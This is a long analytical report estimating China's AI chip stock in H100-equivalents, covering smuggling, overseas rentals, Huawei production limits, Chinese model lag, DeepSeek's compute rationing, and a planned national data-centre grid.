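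Figures for new supply have the same problem. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* puts China's 2026 supply at up to 3.5 million chips, including 1.6 million from Huawei, about 1 million from Alibaba and Baidu combined, and 300,000 from Cambricon. The 2.9 million chips from these four companies equal only about 1.2 million H100e, assuming Huawei's chips average 0.59 H100e each and the others perform like their makers' earlier models.

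Zakaria's range is probably too wide. It is almost exactly what you get by adding up the lower ends and the upper ends of the four estimates in the table, which would be right only if all four were off in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range shrinks to roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It bases the estimate on evidence from both the diversion and the resale of chips.

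On the export side, Epoch listed court cases and press investigations involving nearly 300,000 H100e, most of it from two cases. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported about 50,000 more chips (about 111,000 H100e) than Nvidia later found at its sites. Epoch reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gave about 530,000 H100e. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the volume each might handle and got about 700,000 H100e.

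The scaling step affects the estimate most. Epoch assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, a rate based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Totals at the two extremes differ eightfold, and Epoch acknowledges that the evidence doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 H100e is lower than Epoch's mostly because the two assume different mixes of smuggled chips. Both estimates build on work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Zakaria counted each of these as one H100e, while Epoch's reworking of the CNAS model gives 103,000 H100e because it treats about a third of the chips as older A100s. For 2025, Epoch assumes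 that about half the smuggled chips were Blackwells, which count for 2.5 H100e each, and gets 480,000 H100e against Zakaria's 312,000. Zakaria had estimated 240,000 for 2025 but raised the figure by 30% after news of the Supermicro indictment.

Customs records offer a partial check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of those servers may already appear in Epoch's list of cases, and two countries' trade figures often differ for reasons other than smuggling.

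Smuggling seems to have fallen well short of demand in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that a B300 rack priced at about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million in China.

The total is nearly the same with either smuggling figure. Epoch says the nearly 300,000 H100e in known smuggling cases equal about a quarter of everything China had legally imported or produced, which implies about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100e gives 1.9 million inside China at the end of 2025, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million.

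### Rented chips

Zakaria called his figure for rented chips "the mother of all uncertainties". He listed the data centres abroad that Chinese firms were known to use or build, estimated a range of sizes for each, and scaled up the total to allow for sites he hadn't found. The biggest unknown was a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

His estimate of 1 million was probably too high for April. By November, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese firms rented about 1.2 million H100e in large clusters. It also found that overseas sites with likely Chinese tenants had added about 0.7 million between January and October. Subtracting that growth leaves about 0.5 million at the start of the year. This figure is rough because the sites don't cover every rental, but the April estimate may have included capacity that hadn't opened yet.

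The chips that Chinese firms rent overseas are concentrated at a few sites. Epoch tracks overseas data centres linked to Chinese tenants, and about 94% of the capacity it tracks there is at three sites in Johor. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance.

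The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, reached a similar figure in October. According to ServerNews, a Russian technology site, it estimated that Chinese firms would rent about 1 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* adds that about three-quarters of the rented computing power is in Southeast Asia. The 2.8 million forecast now looks too high, because in November 2026, after it was made, the US began requiring licences for most of these rentals. ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in the region, which would have added nearly as much computing power as the rented pool, but the US government returned the applications without a decision.

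### Totals for late 2026

The Institute for Progress estimates the total computing capacity available to Chinese firms at 4.6 million H100e in 2026 and 8.8 million at the end of 2027. It counts the same four sources as ChinaTalk and expects about 65% of the 2027 capacity to come from American-designed chips. Press accounts of the estimate don't give a range.

Most of the difference between 4.6 million and ChinaTalk's 2.8 million comes from a year of new supply. Epoch estimates that China had 1.9 million H100e inside the country at the end of 2025. It expects Huawei to make 880,000 more in 2026, and other Chinese designers might add 200,000. If smuggling continues at its 2025 rate, it will add almost 500,000. That makes about 3.5 million in China, and 1 to 1.2 million rented chips bring the total to between 4.5 and 4.7 million.

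This total leaves out the gaming and workstation cards that Chinese firms have bought to make up for the chips they can't get. Tom's Hardware puts those purchases at more than a million in 2026. The best of these cards do about half as much arithmetic as an H100, so they could add as much as 0.5 million H100e. However, they mainly suit simpler jobs such as reading prompts.

ChinaTalk's November estimate implies a larger total. ChinaTalk puts rented chips at roughly a fifth of China's supply, so 1.2 million rented chips imply a total of about 6 million. If "roughly a fifth" means 17% to 25%, the total is 4.8 to 7 million. The estimate comes from a new model, so the increase since April reflects both real growth and a change of method. ChinaTalk calls the numbers illustrative.

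The Chinese government's figure is 2,592 exaflops of "intelligent computing" at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier, according to ITHome's *工信部：我国已建成 5G 基站 525.4 万座* (2026). An exaflop here is 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The announcement didn't specify a number format, without which the total can't be converted into chips. But Xinhua (2026) gave the figure for June as 2,185 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, and 黃 (2026), in *工信部：正開展算電協同政策研究和標準制定*, quotes a vice-minister giving 1,882 exaflops for March in the same format. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so

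2,592 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.6 million H100e

The equivalent figures for March and June are 1.9 million and 2.2 million. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur of 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026, though IDC may be using the same data as the ministry.

The official figure is compatible with the higher outside estimates, because it probably leaves out chips abroad and chips that aren't yet installed. Owners of smuggled chips also have good reason not to report them. Epoch assumes Huawei's chips take four months from sale to operation. If all the new chips took that long and arrived evenly through the year, about 2.5 million H100e would have been running inside China at the end of September.

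| Estimate | Date of the stock | H100e | Rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (implied) | End of 2025 | 1.9 million | Excluded |
| ChinaTalk, by source | April 2026 | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) | Included |
| Industry ministry (converted) | September 2026 | 2.6 million | Probably excluded |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | 4.6 million | Included |
| ChinaTalk (implied by rented share) | November 2026 | About 6 million (4.8 to 7 million) | Included |
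| Institute for Progress (forecast) | End of 2027 | 8.8 million | Included |

A further estimate of 2.8 million, from ChinaTalk's count of workloads, depends too heavily on a guess about idle chips to settle the matter.

### Chips in large enough clusters

ChinaTalk's estimate of frontier-usable compute includes only chips installed in clusters of more than 2,000, whether in China or rented abroad. If the rented chips, a third of that stock, amount to 1.2 million H100e, the full stock is about 3.6 million, with 2.4 million in China. Chinese firms' implied total of 6 million H100e would then include 4.8 million in China, half of it in clusters too small for the estimate to include.

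Smuggling is one reason the clusters are small. Epoch cites a vendor who told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. Industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* say China also has several large clusters of smuggled hardware, including Blackwells, but far too few to meet the demand for training.

The 2,000-chip threshold is low. DeepSeek-V3's cluster of 2,048 chips would only just pass it, and a run the size of Grok 4's needs 100,000 or more. The rule also ignores chip speed, so it treats 2,000 B300s (5,000 H100e) the same as 2,000 Ascend 910Bs (fewer than 700 H100e). The 3.6 million is therefore an upper limit on what could train the largest models.

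Official figures suggest that few Chinese sites are very large. According to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), China has 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each. These centres would have to average 46,000 H100e, or about 60,000 Ascend 910Cs, to hold all 2.4 million usable H100e. Either much of the usable stock is in clusters of a few thousand chips, the official list misses many sites, or ChinaTalk's estimate is too high.

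### What satellites show at Horinger

One of China's largest data center sites is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its size from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. One of the three zones had so few cooling towers that its buildings probably don't hold AI chips. The other two zones had four buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Vapour above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades suggested that three of these buildings were running. The fourth showed no sign of activity.

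Cottier and Bye then assumed that the three working buildings held the chips Huawei had been selling four months before each opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e in total, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Those 910Cs would be 11% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026. The two also searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one run by VNET at Ulanqab and the other by Huawei at Wuhu.

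Horinger has a fourteenth of Colossus 2's capacity, and Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. At 35% utilisation, a Grok 4-scale run would occupy every working chip at Horinger for about 200 days. It would probably take longer, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

The three sites in Johor are much larger. If they received 94% of the 0.7 million H100e that overseas sites added between January and October, they grew by an average of about 220,000 H100e each, nearly three times Horinger's capacity.

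In April, ChinaTalk wrote that Chinese firms probably couldn't use chips rented abroad for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel between countries. Its November estimate counts these chips among the most useful ones the firms have. The later view makes more sense, because the heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the data center. The developer only has to send in code and training data and retrieve the finished model.

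### Why equal totals can be unequal

Even in a large cluster, weak chips can be less useful than their H100e rating implies. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100e each. One has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest at a few sites. The other has about 7 million chips, nearly all older or weaker, and its 50,000 newest are spread across several clusters. The article argues that only the first country could train the next generation of frontier models.

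Part of the reason is that the newest chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which roughly doubles their speed without raising their H100e rating. Older chips also have slower memory. For example, Huawei's 910C can read 3.2 terabytes a second from memory, compared with 8 for a Blackwell. The network is the most serious problem, because a developer using weaker chips has to split a model across more of them. More of the data then travels between chips, which is much slower than reading it from memory. Eight B200s can read 64 terabytes a second from their own memory but exchange only 14.4 with one another.

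Huawei has tried to reduce this disadvantage by building very large systems. Its CloudMatrix links 384 chips at full speed, compared with 72 in Nvidia's equivalent. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in this area. Huawei planned to ship a system with 8,192 chips in late 2026, but its distant chips will share slower connections, and Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how much that matters.

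The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China. Epoch's estimates give the United States 72% of total compute and China 10%, a ratio of about seven to one. The two figures come from different methods, but a larger gap in training compute would be expected if a smaller share of China's chips than of American chips is suitable for training.

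### What limits Chinese chip production

China's own industry is the largest source of chips within the country, and its main limit is memory. Advanced AI chips use fast memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

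Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, but only by combining memory from several sources.

| Ascend chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that isn't HBM |
| 910C | 430,000 | Remaining stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese-made HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

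Only one chip in six will have Chinese-made HBM. Total output will be 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch expects from Nvidia. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as the domestic supply, which Epoch considers implausible, would raise that share to 11%.

Manufacturing yield, the share of dies that work, is the next limit. If defects are spread evenly over a silicon wafer, the yield falls exponentially as dies get larger:

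yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area)

Epoch gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 mm² with an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, an 800 mm² die would yield only 12%. This may be why Huawei used smaller dies in its newest AI chip, the Ascend 950. It has two dies of about 400 mm² each, while the older 910C has two of about 665 mm². Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. At the example's defect rate, the smaller dies would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%. But the 950 is also slower, at about 0.5 H100e compared with 0.76 for the 910C.

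SMIC also fits fewer transistors into each square millimetre than TSMC, with 113 million in its best mass-production process, about half as many as in the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips will use. American export controls keep the most advanced manufacturing machines out of China, and Epoch doesn't expect Chinese substitutes before 2030. Even if China's memory production in 2030 matches an optimistic forecast, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e that year, at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

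The weaker chips also cost more to buy and run for the same amount of computing. Goldman Sachs estimates that domestic chips provide 10% to 30% as much computing per watt as imported ones and cost two to four times as much for the same computing power, according to UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* (2026). Similarly, Epoch assumes prices of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, at which the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar. The two chips provide about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so Huawei's is a better buy for serving models than for training them. Real output may be lower than these specifications suggest. UDN also reports that servers with Huawei's 910B and 910C produce a sixth to a third as many tokens as those with H800s, although the chips' arithmetic speeds are 34% and 76% of an H800's.

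China's data centres have room for many more chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that they have more than 24 gigawatts of capacity, second only to the United States. ByteDance alone is on course to reach 5.3 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Another 20 gigawatts are in planning or under construction. In July, Goldman Sachs found that Chinese customers were filling new data centres more slowly than expected, partly because both domestic and imported chips were scarce.

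## What has China's stock supported so far?

On paper, China's 3.6 million frontier-usable H100e could supply two firms of OpenAI's size or five of SpaceXAI's, with little left over. In practice, at least nine Chinese companies released their own large models in 2026: Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Meituan, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Tencent, Xiaomi and Z.ai. The best of these models trail the American leaders by months, and hundreds of millions of people use Chinese AI. This appears to be evidence against the idea that a country can have enough chips for training but too few for wide use, although DeepSeek, the most closely watched of the nine, rations its largest model. It is not obvious whether the cause is chips, money or something else.

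### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also compares closed models with open-weight ones, which in 2026 have come largely from China. Since January, the best open-weight models have lagged closed ones by four months on average, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The two averages are not evidence that China's lag has shrunk, because the four-month figure covers less than a year and includes open models from any country.

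Government testers found a longer lag for DeepSeek. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro through a suite of benchmarks in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

Moonshot's Kimi K3, which followed in July, came closer on general tests. A day after the announcement, scaling01 (2026) reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* that K3 ranked third on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, K3 was ahead of Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, but Moonshot chose which benchmarks to include.

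K3 did much worse in its most detailed independent test, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only hacking skills. In one exercise, models had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. K3 completed the full attack in one of ten attempts.

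Those results are preliminary, and the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so customers wouldn't see quite the same gap. They do show that K3 falls furthest behind on the longest and hardest tasks, a weakness that an average over many benchmarks can hide. The trend still favours the Chinese models. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, the British institute found that the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity had shrunk during the year.

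| Source | What it compares | Gap behind the American leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 in a simulated network attack, July 2026 | Step 17 of 32, against 28.5 |
| DeepSeek's founder (leaked, unconfirmed) | DeepSeek, mid-2026 | 12 to 18 months |

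Stanford's AI Index for 2026 is more favorable to China than any of these. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the Index found a performance gap of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, and counted 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones. This gap is hard to translate into months because the time it represents depends on how quickly scores are rising.

### What it took to train them

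Chinese developers have come this close with final runs far smaller than Grok 4's. The case that analysts have examined most carefully is LongCat 2.0, the 1.6-trillion-parameter model that Meituan says it trained on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. LongCat is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it uses only a small part of itself for each token, in this case about 48 billion parameters. Tech Buzz China estimated the work with a standard approximation:

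training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For Meituan's 35 trillion tokens, the estimated training compute is 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or about 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

Meituan didn't name the chip but said each one had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out Huawei's 910C and 950 and suggests the older Ascend 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or a similar chip. Huawei has reported 30% utilisation for a well-tuned run on about 6,000 Ascends. At that rate, and allowing for failures and restarts, Meituan's run would take about 1.7 million chip-days, or roughly 33 days on 50,000 chips.

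Tech Buzz China judged Meituan's claim feasible and consistent with everything else the company had published, although nobody outside Meituan can verify it. Meituan hasn't disclosed how long the run took, how often chips failed or how efficiently they worked. Outside benchmarks place LongCat near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier. The evidence therefore supports the idea that a Chinese firm can finish a large training run on Chinese chips, but gives little indication of whether it could train a leading model that way. The cluster was also modest, as 50,000 Ascend 910Bs equal only about 17,000 H100e.

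K3 probably took a little more than twice as much computation. Moonshot hasn't said how much text it used, so Tech Buzz China assumed the same 35 trillion tokens as LongCat and estimated about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The simple formula, with K3's 104 billion active parameters, gives 2.2 × 10²⁵. About 8,000 H100s running for 100 days at 35% utilisation could do that. On Huawei's newest chips, a run of this size would take 50,000 Ascend 950DTs about 49 days, or between 33 and 146 days depending on how well the cluster performed.

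Tech Buzz China estimates that a K3-scale effort on mostly domestic hardware, including research, would take 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year, or 25,000 to 50,000 H100e. At that rate, China's usable stock could support 70 to 140 programmes like Moonshot's, so it is not surprising that the stock has supported nine developers.

However, few of these programmes seem to run on Chinese chips. Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, Huawei announced that its whole range of Ascend systems supported the model, but Gizchina (2026) noted that DeepSeek didn't disclose which chips it had trained on. Reuters later reported that Ascend chips had done some of the training, which could mean the long first stage of training or only the lighter work after it. Tech Buzz China thinks DeepSeek and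 Moonshot still keep Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

An earlier attempt to switch may explain why. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. This is the clearest report of hardware delaying a release. It concerns how well the chips worked, and their number was apparently a lesser problem.

### DeepSeek's rationed model

DeepSeek (2026) released V4 in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. The company's English announcement didn't mention a shortage. But according to an unofficial translation of its notice on DEV Community, a site for programmers, DeepSeek said Pro had "very limited service throughput" because it lacked high-end compute. It expected Pro's price to fall a lot once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived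 in quantity in the second half of the year.

At launch, Pro cost up to 12 times as much as Flash. DeepSeek also attributed this gap to scarce high-end capacity, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*. The difference in chip time is much smaller. Tech Buzz China estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips could in theory process 24 trillion tokens a day with Flash or 6.9 trillion with Pro, a ratio of 3.5. Much of Pro's launch price therefore seems meant to discourage customers from using it.

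In May, DeepSeek made a temporary 75% discount on Pro permanent, which cut the top rate from 24 yuan per million tokens to 6. If Flash's price didn't change, Pro then cost at most three times as much as Flash, close to the ratio of their chip time. Digital Pakistan, citing Reuters, reports that the company didn't confirm whether a better supply of Ascend 950s had made the cut possible. The cut came before the second half of the year, when DeepSeek had expected those chips in bulk. Some may have come early, or demand for Pro at 24 yuan may have been too low to fill the chips DeepSeek already had. The price cut is weak evidence about chip supply, because a company that is losing customers to rivals cuts prices whether or not it has spare chips.

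Other limits stayed in place after the full release of Pro in August. GMI Cloud, which rents out computing power, lists a cap of 500 simultaneous requests for Pro and 2,500 for Flash. DeepSeek (2026) also introduced separate peak and off-peak prices that month, which suggests it had no idle chips at its busiest hours.

DeepSeek's service is also slow, though this is weaker evidence. The model's weights are public, so other companies can host it, and Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析* (2026) compares eight hosts on the same tasks.

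| Host | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| DigitalOcean | 12.1 | $2.20 |
| Nebius | 20.9 | $1.85 |
| DeepSeek | 21.8 | $1.77 |
| Novita | 22.7 | $1.86 |

DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, takes a little over half as long as DeepSeek and charges about a quarter more. Older chips at DeepSeek could explain the difference, but so could larger batches of requests on each chip. Nebius, based in Amsterdam, can buy Nvidia's latest hardware but is barely faster than DeepSeek, which favours larger batches as the explanation.

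DeepSeek's November 2026 limits on free users are harder to explain away, because by then it was serving a small, efficient model.

### Short of chips or short of money

Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* quotes leaked minutes of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. Neither Liang nor the company has confirmed the minutes. According to them, Liang attributed every difference in talent, models and applications between China and the US to computing power. He said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series GPUs, most of them delivered in the previous two months.

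If "H-series" means the H100, DeepSeek has about half a percent of China's usable stock and about one-sixtieth of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Liang puts DeepSeek's computing power at one-twentieth of that of leading American firms, so he may have meant training alone. According to Tech Buzz China, he also said that DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, worth about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. That is equivalent to 10,000 H100e, or half of DeepSeek's total if the 20,000 includes the Huawei chips.

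Because DeepSeek holds such a small share of China's chips, its troubles don't necessarily reflect the country's. A country can have millions of H100e while its most famous developer makes do with 20,000, because other companies hold the rest. In a transcript translated by The Low Down (2026), a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, Liang complains that China has far too many firms building foundation models, while the United States has perhaps three. He says that resources are spread thin and every firm does the same work, and he expects three or four to remain in real competition. He has an obvious interest in that forecast, but splitting research chips among more firms does leave fewer for each.

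Money is also a constraint. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round, including 20 billion from Liang. He told investors that even if the firm spent the whole round on computing, it couldn't afford to train a model with around 800 billion active parameters, which he believes is the size of today's largest. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so DeepSeek's round would have covered about ten weeks of that spending.

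Yet the same $7.4 billion would in principle be enough for DeepSeek to buy all of the roughly 320,000 Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, which would cost $6.4 billion at $20,000 each. DeepSeek would have to outbid other buyers, though. domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China’s AI race* reports that cloud providers and GPU rental companies now want the 950 series too, and that demand may exceed Huawei's target of about 750,000 units. The leaked minutes also describe output as Huawei's main constraint, ahead of its technology and software.

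Money limited small developers before the chip supply did. The R&D compute budgets in Z.ai's and MiniMax's stock-market filings would pay for only about 5,000 to 16,000 H100s each. China's stock of millions of chips was large enough for either company to rent more if it could pay. Investors have since become more willing to fund such developers. Moonshot's latest round grew to $3.5 billion at a $35 billion valuation, according to Tech Buzz China, and the company was already discussing another round.

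ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have the money and the buildings but lack advanced chips. ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT, China's leading maker of memory chips, which also has a long-term deal with Tencent. But ByteDance's and Alibaba's applications for H200s in South-East Asia stalled.

Liang's statement that computing power explains every difference is too strong, because he also describes bottlenecks that have little to do with chips. He says DeepSeek's main weakness after pre-training is a lack of data labelled by skilled people, and that about half of its core researchers now do labelling. At one point he blames the cost of good labelling, but later he says that neither money nor "cards" (GPUs) limits the pace and that American firms started earlier. He also says that research on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after training, needs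 ideas and very few chips.

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, disagrees, even though his company has the most chips to sell. In November 2025, he told a group of programming contestants that the world would have too much computing power, according to Caixin Global (2025). So far the Chinese market has gone the other way, with token prices rising and new data centres filling slowly, partly because of a shortage of chips. China may well have too many data halls, but that is different from having too much computing power.

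### Wide use, mostly of small models

Even so, AI has spread to more than 700 million people in China. Serving the country's reported 500 trillion tokens a day probably takes a few hundred thousand to 1.5 million H100e, well within the 4.5 to 6 million that Chinese firms can use.

These volumes are possible because most of the traffic goes to models that use few parameters per token. Flash, the smaller V4 model, handles an estimated 70% of DeepSeek's agent traffic. Tech Buzz China estimated that demand for DeepSeek's paid services in July was 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. It estimated that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips could realistically serve 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day running mostly Flash, which would meet all of that demand. Running only Pro, the larger model, they could serve 3.1 to 4.8 trillion, which would meet only the low end of demand and leave no capacity for research. These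 estimates are rough, and few outsiders have measured the hardware. In October DeepSeek claimed 155 trillion tokens a day from a single cluster, so either its traffic grew more than fifteenfold in a few months or the July estimate was far too low.

China's stock would support much less traffic if Chinese users wanted the largest models. Suppose that today's traffic runs on models with about 50 billion active parameters, the size of V4-Pro, and that chip time rises in proportion to active parameters. Moving a tenth of the tokens to a model with 800 billion active parameters would multiply the chips needed by 0.9 + (0.1 × 16), or 2.5. The upper estimate would rise from 1.5 million H100e to 3.75 million, most of what China has. One of the investors at Liang's meeting remarked that a model of that size is hard to serve even in the United States.

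Serving already takes chips away from research. CAICT forecast that serving would make up 70.5% of computing load. If the same share applied to all the chips Chinese firms can use, about 1.3 to 1.8 million H100e would remain for all training and experiments in the country. OpenAI had roughly 870,000 for its own R&D at the end of 2025. An even split of China's remainder among nine developers would give each one 150,000 to 200,000, about what a single frontier developer needed in 2024 or 2025. The actual split is very uneven, as DeepSeek's 20,000 shows, and a share of load isn't quite the same as a share of chips. Still, developers with research fleets of the size needed one or two years earlier could be expected to produce models somewhat behind the frontier, as Chinese developers have done.

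Service quality also depends on the kind of chip. In a 2026 article from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, an expert surnamed Zheng says that domestic GPUs already read prompts well but write answers slowly because their memory lags. Tokens generated entirely on Chinese chips may therefore arrive later than those from high-end foreign ones. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek still generated most of its tokens on Western hardware in September 2025. By mid-2026, Tech Buzz China judged that Huawei's chips could plausibly carry DeepSeek's paid traffic. It rates one Nvidia GB300 as worth three to five Huawei Ascend chips for serving and eight to ten for large training runs. Huawei's growing output therefore relieves the shortage in serving sooner than in training.

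### The state's plan to pool chips

If part of the problem is that China's chips are spread thinly across too many owners, the state could pool them. In June 2026, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) reported a draft plan for a national network of AI data centres, with domestic chips making up 80% of the hardware and a target date of 2028. The $295 billion equals only about four months of capital spending by Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft at their rate in the third quarter of 2026.

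The plan may still be too large for Chinese factories. Suppose the state spends half the money on chips, and four-fifths of that half on Ascend 950DTs at $20,000 each. It would need 5.9 million of them, or about 3 million H100e. Epoch AI projects that Huawei will make roughly a million H100e a year, so the grid would take its entire output for three years and leave none for companies that want to buy their own. James also sees local chip production as the obstacle to the 2028 date. More money would let the state decide who gets Huawei's chips, but it would not add many to the total.

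A pool of different chips also can't do everything a uniform one can. China's other accelerators, from Cambricon, Iluvatar CoreX, Biren, Kunlunxin, Moore Threads and several internet companies, use different software, number formats and connections. Tech Buzz China found little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several makers' chips. Software such as SenseTime's SenseCore and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's DeepLink can instead send separate jobs to whichever hardware suits them. With such tools, a national grid could handle customer service bots, fine-tuning and small experiments for thousands of firms, which would free the large Ascend and Nvidia clusters for the main training runs.

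Direct state support for the leading developers is harder to trace. Liang told his investors that the government wouldn't give him "a single cent" and that DeepSeek had to survive as a company. But the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund bought shares in DeepSeek, as did Tencent, JD.com and the battery maker Contemporary Amperex Technology. The state fund's investment gives DeepSeek money and possibly priority for Huawei's chips, though the company hasn't confirmed that priority and it isn't in the minutes.

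## What can countries with far smaller stocks support?

In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. All other countries shared the remaining tenth. Many of their governments now have chip programmes, mostly of tens of thousands of chips. A stock of 50,000 H100s is a good test case because in January 2025 the US government set roughly that number as the three-year import limit for most countries.

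### What 50,000 chips can do

Suppose a country puts all 50,000 H100s into one training run for 100 days at 35% utilisation. The run formula gives

50,000 × (989 × 10¹² FLOP per second) × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is 30% of the estimate for Grok 4 and about six times the estimate for Kimi K3. The country would have no chips left to answer requests during those 100 days.

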